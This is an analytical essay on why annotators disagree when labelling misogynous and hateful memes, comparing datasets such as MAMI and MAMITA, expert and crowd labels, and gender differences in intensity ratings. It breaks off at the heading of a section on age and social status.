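The 65 teams in the main task competed on macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for misogynous and harmless memes. The best team scored 0.834 and the median team 0.679. The organisers' best baseline model scored 0.650.

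When annotators disagree about a meme, a system marked wrong may have given the same answer as the minority, and nobody can tell how often this happens in the Hateful Memes Challenge. MAMI's test memes were labelled unanimously, so a wrong answer matches no annotator's label. The leaderboard is therefore a fairly clean measure of how well software recognises misogyny that three people recognised, and how well it avoids flagging memes that three people found harmless.

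Three matching answers do not guarantee wider agreement, however. If 70 percent of potential annotators would call a meme misogynous and 30 percent would not, three chosen at random will all agree 37 percent of the time (0.7³ + 0.3³). A larger group would probably disagree about some of the test memes. Fersini and colleagues did not ask new annotators to label the test set, so there is no human score to compare with the software's score.

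The leaderboard cannot measure how systems handle contested memes. If the organisers had drawn the test set at random from the 11,000 released memes, about 317 of its 1,000 memes would have been contested. Two systems that each classify 90 percent of the unanimous memes correctly would tie on the leaderboard, even if one is always certain and the other gives a probability near 50 percent when people would disagree. A moderation team would probably prefer the second, because it could send the uncertain memes to a person. Researchers who want to predict disagreement can't use the official test set, so Rizzi and colleagues set aside a tenth of the training memes for testing, and Maqbool also had to test on training memes.

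About a third of the training memes have a gold label that one of the three annotators rejected, and training on hard labels treats every label as equally certain. The test set, however, contains only memes on which the annotators all agreed.

The unanimous memes were unexpectedly harder for software to classify. *SRCB at SemEval-2022 Task 5* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the winning system, built at Samsung's research centre in Beijing. While choosing its components, the team tested several models on held-back training memes and then on the official test set. A model that used both image and text scored 84.3 on the held-back memes and 72.1 on the test set. A text-only model fell from 90.1 to 65.4. The held-back scores may be slightly inflated, since the team also used those memes to choose between models, but this is unlikely to account for a drop of 25 points.

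Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to differences between the two sets and to a large number of "ambiguous" and difficult memes in the test set. Those memes were ambiguous to the software, but the three annotators had agreed on every one, so a model's uncertainty is a poor guide to whether people will disagree.

The competing teams seem to have found the harmless test memes harder to classify than the misogynous ones. Of the 500 harmless memes, 109 were mistaken for misogynous by at least three quarters of the teams, and 220 by at least half. Only 12 of the 500 misogynous memes were mistaken for harmless by at least three quarters of the teams.

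According to Fersini and colleagues, 38 percent of the 109 memes contained words or phrases common in misogynous memes, such as "kitchen", "dishwasher" or "make me a sandwich". Close-up pictures of women, often emphasising the neckline or make-up, appeared in 31 percent. About a tenth showed a famous actor or character common in memes of all kinds, such as Ryan Gosling. Seven began like a typical misogynous meme and then reversed its meaning with another picture or line of text. Many systems had apparently learned which words and pictures go with misogyny without learning to recognise when a meme used them harmlessly. That would also explain why the text-only model lost so much.

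The third-placed team, RIT Boston, got its high score partly by labelling some of the test memes by hand and adding them to its training data. This tactic works better on memes that the annotators labelled unanimously, because a team member's label is then more likely to match the hidden gold label.

Researchers still use the same test set. *MemeWeaver* (2026), which presents a system that detects sexism and misogyny by comparing memes with one another, keeps the official split between training and test memes. Bhaskar and colleagues tested vision-language models on MAMI and included the annotators' definition of misogynous in the prompt, though the models may still apply it differently than the annotators did.

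### The kitchen memes

The competition also had a separate ranking for the types of misogyny, which 41 teams entered. For stereotype, the most common error was again a false positive. At least 31 of the teams found a stereotype in 97 of the 650 test memes whose gold labels did not include one. (The paper gives this share as 27.7 percent, but 97 out of 650 is 14.9 percent.) Most often, these memes paired a picture of a man with text about cooking that alluded to the stereotype of women as cooks.

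Fersini and colleagues looked at these errors and found that the software was arguably right about some of the memes. The annotators had not labelled these memes as stereotypes, but the memes could be examples of benevolent sexism, a term from the psychologists Peter Glick and Susan Fiske for a prejudice that seems to value women more than men but ties their value to traditional roles. For example, a meme might praise women as wonderful cooks and so imply that cooking is their purpose.

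The organisers kept the annotators' labels instead of correcting them because they believed the labels reflected what most people think today. They acknowledged that benevolent sexism is hard to detect and that people disagree about whether it is sexism.

Their decision is defensible if a gold label is meant to record how ordinary people read a meme. If experts had overruled the annotators only where software pointed to a possible mistake, the labels would have mixed two standards, and which memes were corrected would have depended on the competing systems' errors. The corrections would also have changed the answers after the teams had submitted their predictions.

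But the claim about society goes well beyond the evidence. Three crowd annotators judged each meme, and the organisers have not published their ages, genders or countries of birth. Even a unanimous vote is therefore weak evidence of what most people think in any particular society. The decision is also hard to reconcile with the annotators' definition of misogynous, which covers even weak and implicit sexism. Under that definition, someone who counts benevolent sexism as sexism could reasonably call a meme misogynous for praising women as cooks. A vision-language model that did so with Bhaskar and colleagues' prompt would lose points.

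The order of the questions may also have affected the labels. Annotators could choose stereotype only after calling a meme misogynous. Someone who thought a kitchen meme relied on a cliché about women but was harmless could not record the cliché. The missing stereotype label may therefore mean only that the annotators found the meme inoffensive. If the organisers had asked about stereotypes separately, the annotators' labels might have differed less from the software's.

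The paper's example of a disputed kitchen meme is labelled "not misogynous". All three annotators must have agreed on that label, because the meme is in the test set. The disagreement was between the annotators and researchers who knew the psychological theory, so publishing the individual votes would not have exposed it. Kappa does not capture it either, because it measures only disagreement among annotators.

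Fersini and colleagues leave open whether the systems had detected subtle prejudice or had only recognised a kitchen setting. The second explanation seems more likely for most of the errors, because many systems also misread harmless memes containing words like "dishwasher". A better test would pair memes that praise women for cooking with memes that just show someone cooking. A system that had learned to recognise benevolent sexism would flag only the first kind.

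## What in a meme divides annotators?

The three MAMI annotators gave different answers on 3,492 of the 10,000 training memes. Disagreement can come from a careless click, a joke with two meanings, a reference that one annotator doesn't recognise, or different opinions about what is misogynous. Adding another annotator's vote may correct a careless click, but it won't help if none of the annotators recognises the reference.

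### Four sources of disagreement

Rizzi and colleagues, who studied the contested MAMI memes, cite a taxonomy from *Why Don't You Do It Right?* (2023). Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues designed its four categories for offensive tweets, but the categories also fit memes.

The simplest cause of disagreement is careless labelling. If someone labelled Facebook AI's skunk meme as hateful even after roses had replaced the skunk, the most likely explanation would be inattention.

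A meme is ambiguous if it supports more than one reading, often because of sarcasm or wordplay. *Deciphering Implicit Hate* (Botelho, Vidgen and Hale, 2021) includes, as an example of hate in the form of a joke, a meme that asks how Donald Trump will deport all the "illegal aliens" and answers "Juan by Juan". The pun could be read as mocking Trump's plan or people called Juan.

A meme may have a clear meaning that an annotator misses because they lack the relevant facts. *MemeCULT-1K* (2026), a dataset of South Asian memes, includes one about two cricketers, Mushfiqur Rahim and Nurul Hasan, who made similar fielding mistakes. An annotator who doesn't recognise them could mistake the meme for an insult to the players' nationality or religion.

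The last category is subjectivity, where annotators understand a meme the same way but judge it differently because of their beliefs or background. Two people can agree that a meme praises women as wonderful cooks and still disagree about whether that is misogynous.

One meme can belong in several categories. The "Juan by Juan" meme came from a tweet with hashtags supporting Trump and his border wall, which point towards the second reading. An annotator who saw only the meme would not see those hashtags. Sandri and colleagues found more than one cause of disagreement for about 40 percent of the contested tweets they examined.

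Subjectivity was judged the most probable cause of disagreement for 1,699 of 2,574 tweets (66 percent), ambiguity for 503, missing information for 360 and carelessness for 12. These shares may not apply to memes, because the tweets were about COVID-19, a US election and Black Lives Matter, which people tend to have strong opinions about, and strict quality checks had already excluded careless crowd annotators.

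The causes are also guesses, because a linguist inferred them from the tweets without asking the annotators for their reasons. The linguist often assumed personal bias when the topic was divisive. A second linguist classified 200 of the tweets, and kappa was 0.591, so the two linguists often disagreed about why annotators had disagreed.

Oversights seem to cause more disagreement when annotators have many things to look for than when they answer a yes-or-no question about hate. For *Detecting Propaganda Techniques in Memes* (2021), annotators checked each meme for 22 techniques, then met to discuss every meme. Most of their differences arose because somebody had overlooked a technique. They could not reach a conclusion on only five memes, which they discarded.

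The taxonomy also has no category for unclear instructions, which can be a major cause of disagreement. *Detecting Harmful Memes and Their Targets* (Pramanick, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) asked annotators whether memes about COVID-19 were harmless, partially harmful or very harmful. Kappa rose from 0.295 in a trial with 200 memes to 0.695 in the main round, after the annotators had practised.

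*MOMENTA* (2021) describes a similar trial, in which annotators discussed their disagreements and then labelled the same memes again. Kappa rose from 0.241 to 0.704 on the COVID-19 memes. The 0.704 is probably inflated, because the annotators had just heard each other's answers, but kappa was still 0.683 on the full set. Discussion can't change annotators' backgrounds, so much of the early disagreement was probably about what "partially harmful" meant.

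### Scoring words and objects

Rizzi and colleagues looked for specific words and objects that make disagreement more likely. They used 90 percent of the MAMI training memes to score every word that appeared at least ten times, along with 14 image tags, such as "woman" or "cat", which image-recognition software had assigned. For each word or tag, they calculated:

score = probability that a meme containing it is unanimous − probability that it is contested

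The score is 1 if every meme with the word is unanimous and −1 if every one is contested. Since the two probabilities add up to 1, the score can be converted back into a percentage of unanimous memes.

| Word or image tag | Score | Memes with a unanimous label |
|---|---|---|
| "whale" (word) | 1.00 | 100% |
| "crockery" (tag) | 0.49 | 75% |
| "nudity" (tag) | 0.46 | 73% |
| All training memes | 0.30 | 65% |
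| "woman" (tag) | 0.26 | 63% |
| "dishwasher" (tag) | 0.00 | 50% |
| "Miley" (word) | −0.45 | 28% |
| "market" (word) | −0.64 | 18% |

A tag unrelated to agreement would score about 0.30, not 0, because annotators were unanimous on 65 percent of the memes and divided on 35 percent. Rizzi and colleagues note that no tag has a negative score and conclude that the tags are weakly related to agreement. However, memes tagged "crockery" had more agreement than average, and those tagged "woman" had slightly less. Annotators were divided on half of the memes tagged "dishwasher", which is clearly more than average. This is consistent with the trouble with kitchen memes in the MAMI competition, although the number of memes with each tag is unknown.

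A high score doesn't indicate which label the annotators agreed on. "Whale" is a common insult about women's bodies, while "flu" rarely has anything to do with misogyny, but both words score 1.00.

Rizzi and colleagues attribute the low score of "market" to the phrase "sexual marketplace". People who use it often argue that women have more power than men in choosing partners, while critics say it reduces relationships to transactions and women to their sexual desirability. Annotators may therefore have understood these memes but disagreed about the idea behind them. The researchers also contrast "Miley" with "Bernie", which scores 1.00. Memes tend to mock Bernie Sanders for his politics but Miley Cyrus for her body or personal life, so it is harder to tell whether a joke about her is misogynous.

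These explanations are plausible, but the most extreme scores may rest on very few memes. A word would score −0.64 if annotators were unanimous on 2 of the 11 memes containing it. A word found in only ten memes has about a 1.3 percent chance (0.65¹⁰) of scoring 1.00 even if it has no effect on agreement. Five words scored 1.00, as would be expected by chance if about 370 words appeared in only ten memes each. "Hotel", "award" and "coke" are also among the ten lowest-scoring words, and it is hard to see why any of them would divide annotators.

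### Predicting which memes are contested

Rizzi and colleagues predicted whether a new meme would be contested by taking the sum, mean, median or minimum of the scores of its words and tags. For example, if a meme's only scored word is "market" (−0.64) and its only tag is "woman" (0.26), its mean score is −0.19 and its minimum is −0.64. When they used the minimum, predicting disagreement for scores below 0 worked best, so this meme would be predicted to be contested.

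They tested the method on the remaining tenth of the training memes. The best F1, averaged over unanimous and contested memes, was 0.53 using only words, 0.52 using only image tags and 0.55 using both. The best combined method scored 0.69 on unanimous memes but 0.42 on contested ones. Random guessing would score about 0.49 overall and 0.4 on contested memes, so the method is hardly better than chance at finding the contested memes it was designed to detect.

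Larger models did no better. CLIP, which processes image and text together, scored 0.52 overall and 0.42 on contested memes. BERT, which uses only text, scored 0.40 overall and 0 on contested memes.

Part of the problem is that adding up separate scores ignores how a picture changes the meaning of a sentence. Rizzi and colleagues show two MAMI memes with identical text and different pictures. Two of the three annotators who labelled the first meme called it misogynous, but all three who labelled the second agreed that it was not. The words have the same scores in both memes, so only the image tags can distinguish the memes, and the tags are too weak to predict disagreement. However, this is only one pair, and different people may have labelled each meme.

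The target, whether three annotators agreed, is also unreliable, because three others might have split differently. If one in five people would reject the usual label for a meme, three annotators chosen at random would all agree only 52 percent of the time. Even a model given the exact split in public opinion could barely beat chance at predicting whether the dataset counts that meme as contested. The low scores therefore show that individual words and objects, at least in this dataset, are poor predictors of whether three particular people will agree, but they don't prove that disagreement has little to do with a meme's content.

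### Does combining image and text cause disagreement?

Annotators may disagree more about memes because they have to combine a picture with text. Botelho and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They had two annotators, each with at least four weeks of training, relabel each of 5,000 English tweets with images from an older dataset. The annotators chose between hate, counterspeech, a reclaimed slur and none of these. They also recorded whether they had relied on the text, the image or both, and whether any hate was explicit or implicit.

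Kappa was 0.40, compared with 0.15 for the older labels. The annotators differed on at least one of the three questions for 51 percent of the tweets. They agreed less often about tweets that relied on both image and text than about those that relied only on text.

Botelho and colleagues suggest that having both image and text helps annotators work out what a tweet means, but that would lead to more agreement on those tweets, not less. A simpler explanation is that annotators turned to the image when the text was unclear. They saw both parts of every tweet before choosing "text", "image" or "both", so the comparison can't show what adding an image does and may only reflect that unclear tweets are harder to label.

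In experiments that controlled what annotators were given, however, they agreed more when they had the full material. In the Spanish videos of MuSeD, agreement about sexism was higher for the whole video than for the text alone. In *MuSaG* (Scott, Züfle and Niehues, 2025), annotators judged whether 214 statements from German satirical television shows were sarcastic. Kappa was 0.623 when they had both sound and picture, and 0.594 when they had only one of the sound, the picture or the transcript. This difference is small, and results from video may not apply to memes.

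An older experiment seems to contradict this. In *Detecting Sarcasm in Multimodal Social Platforms* (2016), kappa for Instagram posts was 0.38 when crowd annotators saw only the text and 0.21 when they also saw the image. But the second round included only posts that most annotators had not found sarcastic from the text, and removing the obviously sarcastic posts could have lowered kappa by itself. The researchers also filtered out posts that might contain memes.

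The image affects what a meme means. When the annotators for *Detecting Propaganda Techniques in Memes* had only the text, they found 266 smears (attempts to damage someone's reputation). Once they saw the whole meme, they found smears in 602 of the 950 memes, so the image must have revealed one in at least 336. But the team settled these labels by discussion, so they don't show whether the image made annotators agree more or less.

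Annotators can also agree closely about memes that combine image and text. *AHA-MEMES* (Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues, 2026) reports a kappa of 0.91 for whether 5,000 Arabic memes were hateful. The three annotators were native speakers with several rounds of training, and their guidelines settled some borderline cases in advance. For example, a rude meme counted as hateful only if it attacked a protected group. The memes may also have been clearer than average, because the researchers used an AI model to help select them.

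Memes that depend on both image and text probably divide annotators because they leave more for the reader to infer. Combining the two doesn't seem to cause disagreement by itself. Researchers could test this by showing the same memes to three separate groups, one with only the text, one with only the image and one with both.

### Jokes, irony and slurs

The Arabic annotators agreed less on how to classify harmless memes than on the type of attack in hateful ones. Kappa was 0.67 when they labelled harmless memes as humour, sarcasm or "other", and 0.75 for the type of attack. So annotators can agree that a meme is harmless but disagree on which of these labels fits it.

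Irony divides annotators more when the label depends on what the meme's author meant. A sexist sentence may be the author's own opinion or a parody of someone else's, and a meme rarely comes with an explanation. Arcos and colleagues report a kappa of only about 0.19 for the author's intention on the EXIST memes.

*What is Beneath Misogyny* (2025), which presents another dataset of misogynous memes, also names humour, irony and double meanings as the main difficulties in labelling, despite an average kappa of 0.82. That figure is hard to interpret because it averages a separate Fleiss's kappa for each of the three annotators, while the coefficient normally measures agreement among a whole group.

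Annotators find it harder to agree on whether a meme is hateful than on most of its other features. In *Dissecting the Meme Magic* (2021), a study of why memes go viral, annotators could choose from 35 labels for features such as the type of image and the emotion it shows. "Hateful" was one of only three labels with a kappa below 0.4. The other two described a character's movement as emotional or absent.

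Obvious visual symbols seem to prevent disagreement. *AnimalFarm* (2026) tested whether AI image generators would make hateful pictures with animal characters. Two annotators agreed on 96 percent of the pictures, but alpha was only 0.562 because most pictures got the same label. The annotators rarely disagreed about a noose or a slave market, but they did disagree about colours and clothes that might have been meant as hateful. A third annotator settled the disagreements and labelled 66 percent of the contested pictures "hateful". Perhaps one of the first two had often missed a hostile detail, although the third may have been stricter. These were newly generated pictures, not memes from social media.

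Explicit words produce agreement less reliably than explicit symbols do. To their surprise, Botelho and colleagues found that annotators agreed more about implicit hate than about explicit hate. One possible reason is that the guidelines explained implicit hate in more detail. Another is that people sometimes use slurs about their own group, and a tweet often doesn't reveal who wrote it. Initial agreement was 29 percent for hateful tweets but only 14 percent for reclaimed slurs. This casts some doubt on Facebook AI's assumption that a slur is hateful whatever the image, because an annotator who thinks the author belongs to the group may disagree.

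### Knowledge that the meme doesn't provide

Some memes make sense only to people who know about a particular person, event or stereotype. *ExPO-HM* identifies these, and memes whose hostility takes several steps of reasoning to uncover, as the two hardest kinds for its hate-detection model. It notes that people may misread both. In one hateful meme, a false story about human DNA in a goat carcass is presented as "proof" that Muhammad existed. The model identified the story as absurd but missed the attack on Muslims. An annotator who didn't know the stereotype behind the joke could easily make the same mistake.

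*Are Large Language Models Chronically Online Surfers?* (2025) offers indirect evidence that differences in knowledge divide annotators. People rated explanations of Chinese internet memes, in this case popular phrases without images. Kappa was above 0.7 for abbreviations, about 0.4 for puns and below 0.3 for slang. The researchers suspect that some annotators knew the culture behind the slang better than others, but they didn't measure this, and each kappa comes from a single batch of phrases.

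Cultural knowledge may also partly explain why annotators from different countries gave the same label only 74 percent of the time in the Multi3Hate study by Bui and colleagues.

Giving annotators the background facts they lack might reduce disagreement. Each meme in *MemeCULT-1K* has a short note on its cultural background, and the annotators for *MMSD3.0* (2025), a dataset of sarcastic posts with images, could look things up online. The *MMSD3.0* annotators reached a kappa of 0.816, but there was no comparison group without internet access, so it is unclear how much the searches contributed. Agreement may also have been high because the annotators were graduate students who specialised in material that combines images and text, and because the dataset excluded harmful content.

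*IRON-Meme* (2026) tested whether AI models could identify the roles that people and groups play in political memes. Adding information about a meme's template, the familiar picture that people reuse with new text, did not improve the results. Sites such as Know Your Meme mostly explain where a template comes from, but the researchers suspect that the models needed to know how people normally use it. The same information might help human annotators more, but the experiment didn't test that.

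Some datasets have high agreement partly because their creators removed the memes that annotators didn't understand. *Text or Image?* (Aggarwal, Mehrabanian and colleagues, 2024) reports an alpha of 0.8 for a small set of altered hateful memes. Annotators could reject any meme they lacked the knowledge to understand, and a single rejection excluded it.

Researchers can have a similar effect by choosing their annotators. In *TrollsWithOpinion* (Suryawanshi, Chakravarthi and colleagues, 2021), 24 volunteers first labelled a trial set of memes that might be trolling. The researchers attributed the volunteers' disagreements to subjectivity because memes are vague and aimed at people who share certain ideas, but that explanation also covers ambiguity and missing information. They then kept the two men and two women whose answers best matched one researcher's labels, so the final annotators already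 tended to read memes as that researcher did.

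## Do experts and the public label the same memes alike?

Annotators chosen for matching a researcher's labels are a poor guide to how the public reads a meme. The two Milano-Bicocca datasets allow a better comparison because they have labels from both experts and crowd annotators. In the first, the experts' label matched the crowd's majority label on 93 percent of memes. In the second, crowd annotators agreed with each other far less than the experts did, although part of that gap comes from the number of people who labelled each meme.

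### 800 memes on which the experts agreed

*Benchmark dataset of memes with text transcriptions for automatic detection* (Gasparini, Rizzi and colleagues, 2022) describes memes collected from social media and meme websites, beginning in late 2018. Three "domain experts", whose field the paper doesn't specify, labelled every meme as misogynistic or not. The researchers kept 800 memes on which all three agreed, half of them misogynistic. The experts also recorded whether each misogynistic meme was aggressive and whether it was ironic.

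The crowd annotators were 60 people aged between 20 and 50, recruited through the platform Figure Eight. Three of them labelled each of the 800 memes, and nobody could label more than 40, so all 60 must have reached the limit. They saw the memes one at a time, in random order. For each one, they first answered "In your opinion, is this meme misogynistic?" Those who said yes then answered separate questions about irony and aggressiveness. The researchers gave them no definitions, because they wanted each person's own perception.

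The crowd annotators were unanimous on 554 memes and split two to one on the other 246. Their majority label differed from the experts' label on 59 of the 800 memes. Only the experts labeled 45 of these misogynistic, and only the crowd labeled the other 14 that way. Because the experts had put 400 memes in each category, random mistakes would have gone in each direction about equally often. The crowd therefore seems to have needed more convincing that a meme was misogynistic, or to have missed something that the experts noticed.

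The expert and public labels match on 741 memes, which gives a kappa of about 0.85. This probably overstates how well experts and the public agree on memes in general, because the researchers had already removed every meme that divided the experts, and many of those would presumably have divided the public too. They don't report how many they removed. Surprisingly, members of the public still disagreed with each other on three in ten of the remaining memes.

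The two groups' answers about irony and aggressiveness are harder to compare because they cover different memes. The experts answered for the 400 memes they considered misogynistic, while each crowd annotator answered only for memes they had personally labelled misogynistic. If the groups report different shares of ironic memes, the cause may be disagreement about which memes are misogynistic rather than about which are ironic.

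### Experts and volunteers in MAMITA

MAMITA is an Italian dataset of 1,880 memes, which Fersini and colleagues did not select for agreement. The experts were two men and three women. One man and two women from this group labelled each meme, using the definitions from MAMI. The crowd annotators were 231 volunteers (232 according to the abstract), almost all native Italian speakers. Four to ten of them labelled each meme.

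The volunteers received batches of 40 memes, half of them misogynous according to the experts' preliminary labels. The paper doesn't mention any definitions given to the volunteers. They chose one main type of misogyny for each misogynous meme and rated its intensity, while experts could choose several types.

| | Experts | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators per meme | 3 | 4 to 10 |
| Memes with a unanimous label | 81.43% | 43.14% |
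| Agreement corrected for chance | kappa 0.749 | alpha 0.43 |
| Memes labelled misogynous | 57.71% | 58.82% |
| Objectification* | 76% | 71% |
| Stereotype* | 48% | 56% |
| Violence* | 20% | 30% |
| Body shaming* | 9% | 22% |

*Share of misogynous memes for which at least one annotator chose this type.

The experts labelled about 1,085 memes misogynous and the volunteers about 1,106, but not necessarily the same memes. Fersini and colleagues don't compare the labels meme by meme, so the two groups could differ on anywhere from about 21 memes to several hundred.

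The totals also depend on how the researchers handled ties. A meme counted as misogynous if at least half of the volunteers said it was, so every tied meme counted. This rule raised only the volunteers' total, because three experts can't tie.

All the tied memes are in the misogynous group, and a tied meme is never unanimous. This may explain why volunteers were unanimous on 38 percent of the misogynous memes and 50 percent of the others. Fersini and colleagues conclude from this gap that misogynous content causes more disagreement. But if about 130 memes (7 percent) were tied, moving them to the other group would make the two percentages equal. That many ties is plausible, given that six annotators tied on about 15 percent of the EXIST memes.

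### Larger groups are unanimous less often

The unanimity figures, 81 and 43 percent, are not directly comparable, because a larger group is more likely to include a dissenter. If each annotator independently gave the usual answer to a meme with probability 0.9, three annotators would be unanimous on 73 percent of memes, but seven would be unanimous on only 48 percent.

| Annotators per meme | Chance of a unanimous label |
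|---|---|
| 3 | 73% |
| 4 | 66% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 7 | 48% |
| 10 | 35% |

The drop would be smaller if most disagreements fell on a few difficult memes. Alpha gives a rough estimate of this effect in MAMITA without assuming that annotators are independent. If the volunteers' votes divided about as evenly as their final labels, an alpha of 0.43 means that two volunteers labeling the same meme disagreed roughly 28 percent of the time. With three annotators per meme, the share of contested memes is 1.5 times that, or about 42 percent.

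Three volunteers chosen at random would be unanimous on about 58 percent of memes, compared with 81 percent for the three experts. Comparing groups of equal size shrinks the gap from 38 points to 23, so the difference in group size accounts for about two fifths of the original gap.

Group size may also explain why volunteers seem to have found body shaming so much more often. If each annotator had a 3 percent chance of choosing it for a given meme, the chance that at least one annotator chose it would be 9 percent in a group of three and 19 percent in a group of seven. However, each volunteer could pick only one type, which should have made every type rarer.

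The difference between 0.749 and 0.43 is better evidence that the experts agreed more. Kappa and alpha are nearly interchangeable on a dataset this large, and neither falls just because more people label each meme. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of expertise. The experts had definitions, and each labelled many more memes than a volunteer, which gave them more time to settle on a consistent standard. The volunteers were also a more varied group, whose answers differed by gender, age and social status.

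### Is it the definition that experts share?

The experts may have agreed because they are better at recognising misogyny, or because they all applied the same definition. The best evidence for the second explanation comes from an experiment on text. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20, which all labelled the same 200 tweets.

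One group said whether they personally found each tweet hateful, and reached a kappa of 0.20. Another judged whether each tweet met the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines, and reached 0.78. The last group answered the second group's question with only a short definition, and reached 0.15. Because annotators were assigned to groups at random, differences in expertise are unlikely to explain the result. Detailed guidelines raised agreement by more than the gap between experts and volunteers in MAMITA.

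There is some similar evidence for memes. The annotators who reached a kappa of 0.91 on Arabic memes worked for an outside company, and Kmainasi and colleagues paid about $4,000 to have 5,000 memes labelled. That is less than a dollar per meme, so the annotators were probably not specialists in hate speech, but they had several rounds of training. *From Recognition to Reasoning* (2025) describes a project that relabelled memes from five datasets under one set of definitions. The relabelling changed 2 to 37 percent of the labels, depending on the dataset, and the researchers attribute the changes mainly to differences between the original definitions.

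Definitions don't always produce agreement, though. The MAMI crowd annotators had them too, but their kappa on the training memes was about 0.53. That is closer to the MAMITA volunteers' 0.43 than to the experts' 0.749, although the memes and languages differed.

In *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes* (Jiang, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2024), 43 paid crowd workers relabelled 1,600 social media texts from two older datasets. They received the relevant parts of the original guidelines, but their agreement was barely better than chance (alpha = 0.02). Even people with very different opinions about sexism would normally agree on the obvious cases, so many of the workers may have misunderstood or skipped the guidelines. Röttger and colleagues caution that annotators may need training to apply long guidelines correctly. Annotators probably need both a detailed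 definition and practice in applying it before the definition has much effect.

### Or do experts recognise more?

The 45 memes that only the Milano-Bicocca experts considered misogynistic are consistent with the idea that experts notice things other people miss. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence* (2023), a study of tweets, reports that the political views, moral integrity and sexist attitudes of 109 crowd workers affected how often they agreed with experts. According to Jiang and colleagues, workers with less benevolent sexism and more moral integrity agreed with the experts more. This could mean that prejudice makes sexism harder to see, or that the experts tend to share the values of the workers who agreed with them.

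In several text datasets, experts label less content as sexist than the public does, which is the opposite of what we would expect if experts were simply more sensitive. *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?* (Waseem, 2016) compared labels from feminist and anti-racism activists with labels from crowd annotators on the same 6,909 tweets. The activists labelled 13 percent of the tweets sexist, compared with 19 percent by the crowd's majority vote. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, crowd workers found sexism or misogyny in 503 texts, while the original trained annotators had found it in 346.

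These results don't rule out that experts are better at recognising misogyny, since that includes not seeing it where it is absent. *Subjective Isms?* (2024) may help to explain the results. It argues that a message is hate speech if it contains a stereotype, whether or not a particular reader finds it offensive. On this view, crowd annotators who label whatever offends them are answering the wrong question, and somebody who knows the relevant stereotypes can answer more accurately. The argument is reasonable, but someone still has to define a stereotype and decide, for example, whether praising women as cooks counts as one.

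Waseem's comparison also favoured the experts somewhat. They could skip tweets they were unsure about, and the crowd annotators saw only the rest. Even so, kappa between the experts and the crowd's majority vote was just 0.34. It rose to 0.70 on tweets where the crowd was unanimous, and Waseem suggests saving experts' time by asking them mainly about tweets that divide the crowd.

The largest difference between crowd workers and trained annotators appears in *SemEval-2023 Task 10* (2023), which describes a competition to detect sexist text. The organisers tested both groups on 200 texts that the organisers had already labelled. The crowd workers' majority vote matched those labels for 96 percent of the 57 sexist texts but only 4 percent of the other 143, or about 30 percent overall. The majority vote of 19 trained women matched 96 percent overall.

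The 96 percent is weaker evidence for expertise than it looks, because it partly reflects how the organisers chose the annotators. They hired only people who had passed a screening test on a set of 200 texts, apparently the same ones, and anybody who often disagreed with the organisers' labels would have failed.

Careful selection and training did not settle every case either. Two of the organisers later checked 100 test texts that all ten of the best systems had misclassified. They decided that the gold label was wrong for 24, though 9 of those could reasonably have been labelled either way. These texts were unusually difficult, so the error rate for the whole dataset is probably much lower.

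Experts can also disagree often with one another. In the *BiaSWE* dataset (2025), two to four experts labelled each of 450 Swedish posts. All the experts who labelled a post agreed on whether it was hate speech in 334 cases, or 74 percent. They all called the post hate speech in 172 cases, and at least one did in 288. A dataset that kept one expert's label for each post could therefore contain anywhere from 172 to 288 hateful posts.

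## Do women and men label misogynous memes differently?

Women who labelled MAMITA rated the misogyny in memes as more intense than men did. Fersini and colleagues compared only the intensity ratings by gender, so it is unknown whether women also called more memes misogynous. No other meme dataset seems to have a published comparison of women's and men's labels, so the rest of the evidence comes from AI-generated images and from text.

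### What the intensity ratings leave out

The 231 Italian volunteers were 116 men, 110 women and five people who did not give a gender. The women's average intensity rating was 5.07, and the men's was 4.29. The paper doesn't state the range of the scale, though several of its other questions used seven-point scales.

Volunteers rated a meme's intensity only after calling it misogynous, so each person's average leaves out every meme they didn't consider misogynous. This can hide or reverse a difference between two people. Suppose a woman and a man would both rate three memes 6, 5 and 2. If she calls all three misogynous, her average is 4.3. If he doesn't consider the mildest one misogynous, his average is 5.5, although he called fewer memes misogynous than she did.

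If the women in MAMITA did count more mild memes as misogynous, they must have rated the other memes a good deal higher than the men did, since their average rating was still higher. But they may instead have called the same number of memes misogynous as the men, or fewer. Fersini and colleagues have the annotators' answers, which could settle this. They compared how often different age groups answered "misogynous" but did not compare women with men.

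### Twenty ratings from one person

Fersini and colleagues tested the gender gap with Welch's t-test, which divides the difference between two averages by the uncertainty in that difference. A result above about 2 or below about −2 usually counts as statistically significant. Their result was −13.98, which is negative because the men's average was lower. The p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if women and men did not really differ, was 2.14 × 10⁻⁴³.

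That p-value is much too small, because the test treats every rating as if it came from a different person. With a t of 13.98, a p-value of this size implies about 4,000 separate ratings, or roughly 18 from each of the 226 volunteers who gave a gender. Some people rate everything severely and others rate everything leniently, so twenty ratings from one woman are weaker evidence about women in general than one rating each from twenty women.

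A standard correction uses the number of ratings per person and the correlation between ratings by the same person. The paper doesn't report this correlation. Assuming 20 ratings each and a correlation of 0.3:

inflation = 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.3 = 6.7

corrected t = 13.98 / √6.7 = 5.4

On these assumptions, a volunteer's 20 ratings are worth about as much as three independent ones. The table gives the result for other correlations.

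| Assumed correlation between one person's ratings | Corrected t |
|---|---|
| 0 (every rating independent) | 14.0 |
| 0.1 | 8.2 |
| 0.3 | 5.4 |
| 0.5 | 4.3 |
| 1 (each person gives every meme the same rating) | 3.1 |

The repeated ratings make the result look much more certain than it is, but the gap would still be significant even in the extreme case in the last row.

The correction does not account for differences between the memes that women and men saw. Volunteers labelled batches of 40 memes, and if each person labelled one batch, only about five people saw any given meme. If the batches with harsher memes went mostly to women, the women's average would be higher for that reason alone. Each batch had an even mix of misogynous and harmless memes, which limits the problem, but the misogynous memes could still be more extreme in some batches than in others. Fersini and colleagues also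 don't adjust the gender comparison for age, education or politics, although they asked about all three.

If women's and men's ratings were about equally spread out, the published figures imply a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, so the gap of 0.78 points is a little under half a standard deviation. A randomly chosen rating by a woman would then be higher than a randomly chosen rating by a man about 62 percent of the time, counting ties as half. Women tended to give higher ratings, but many men gave higher ratings than many women.

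### Age and social status

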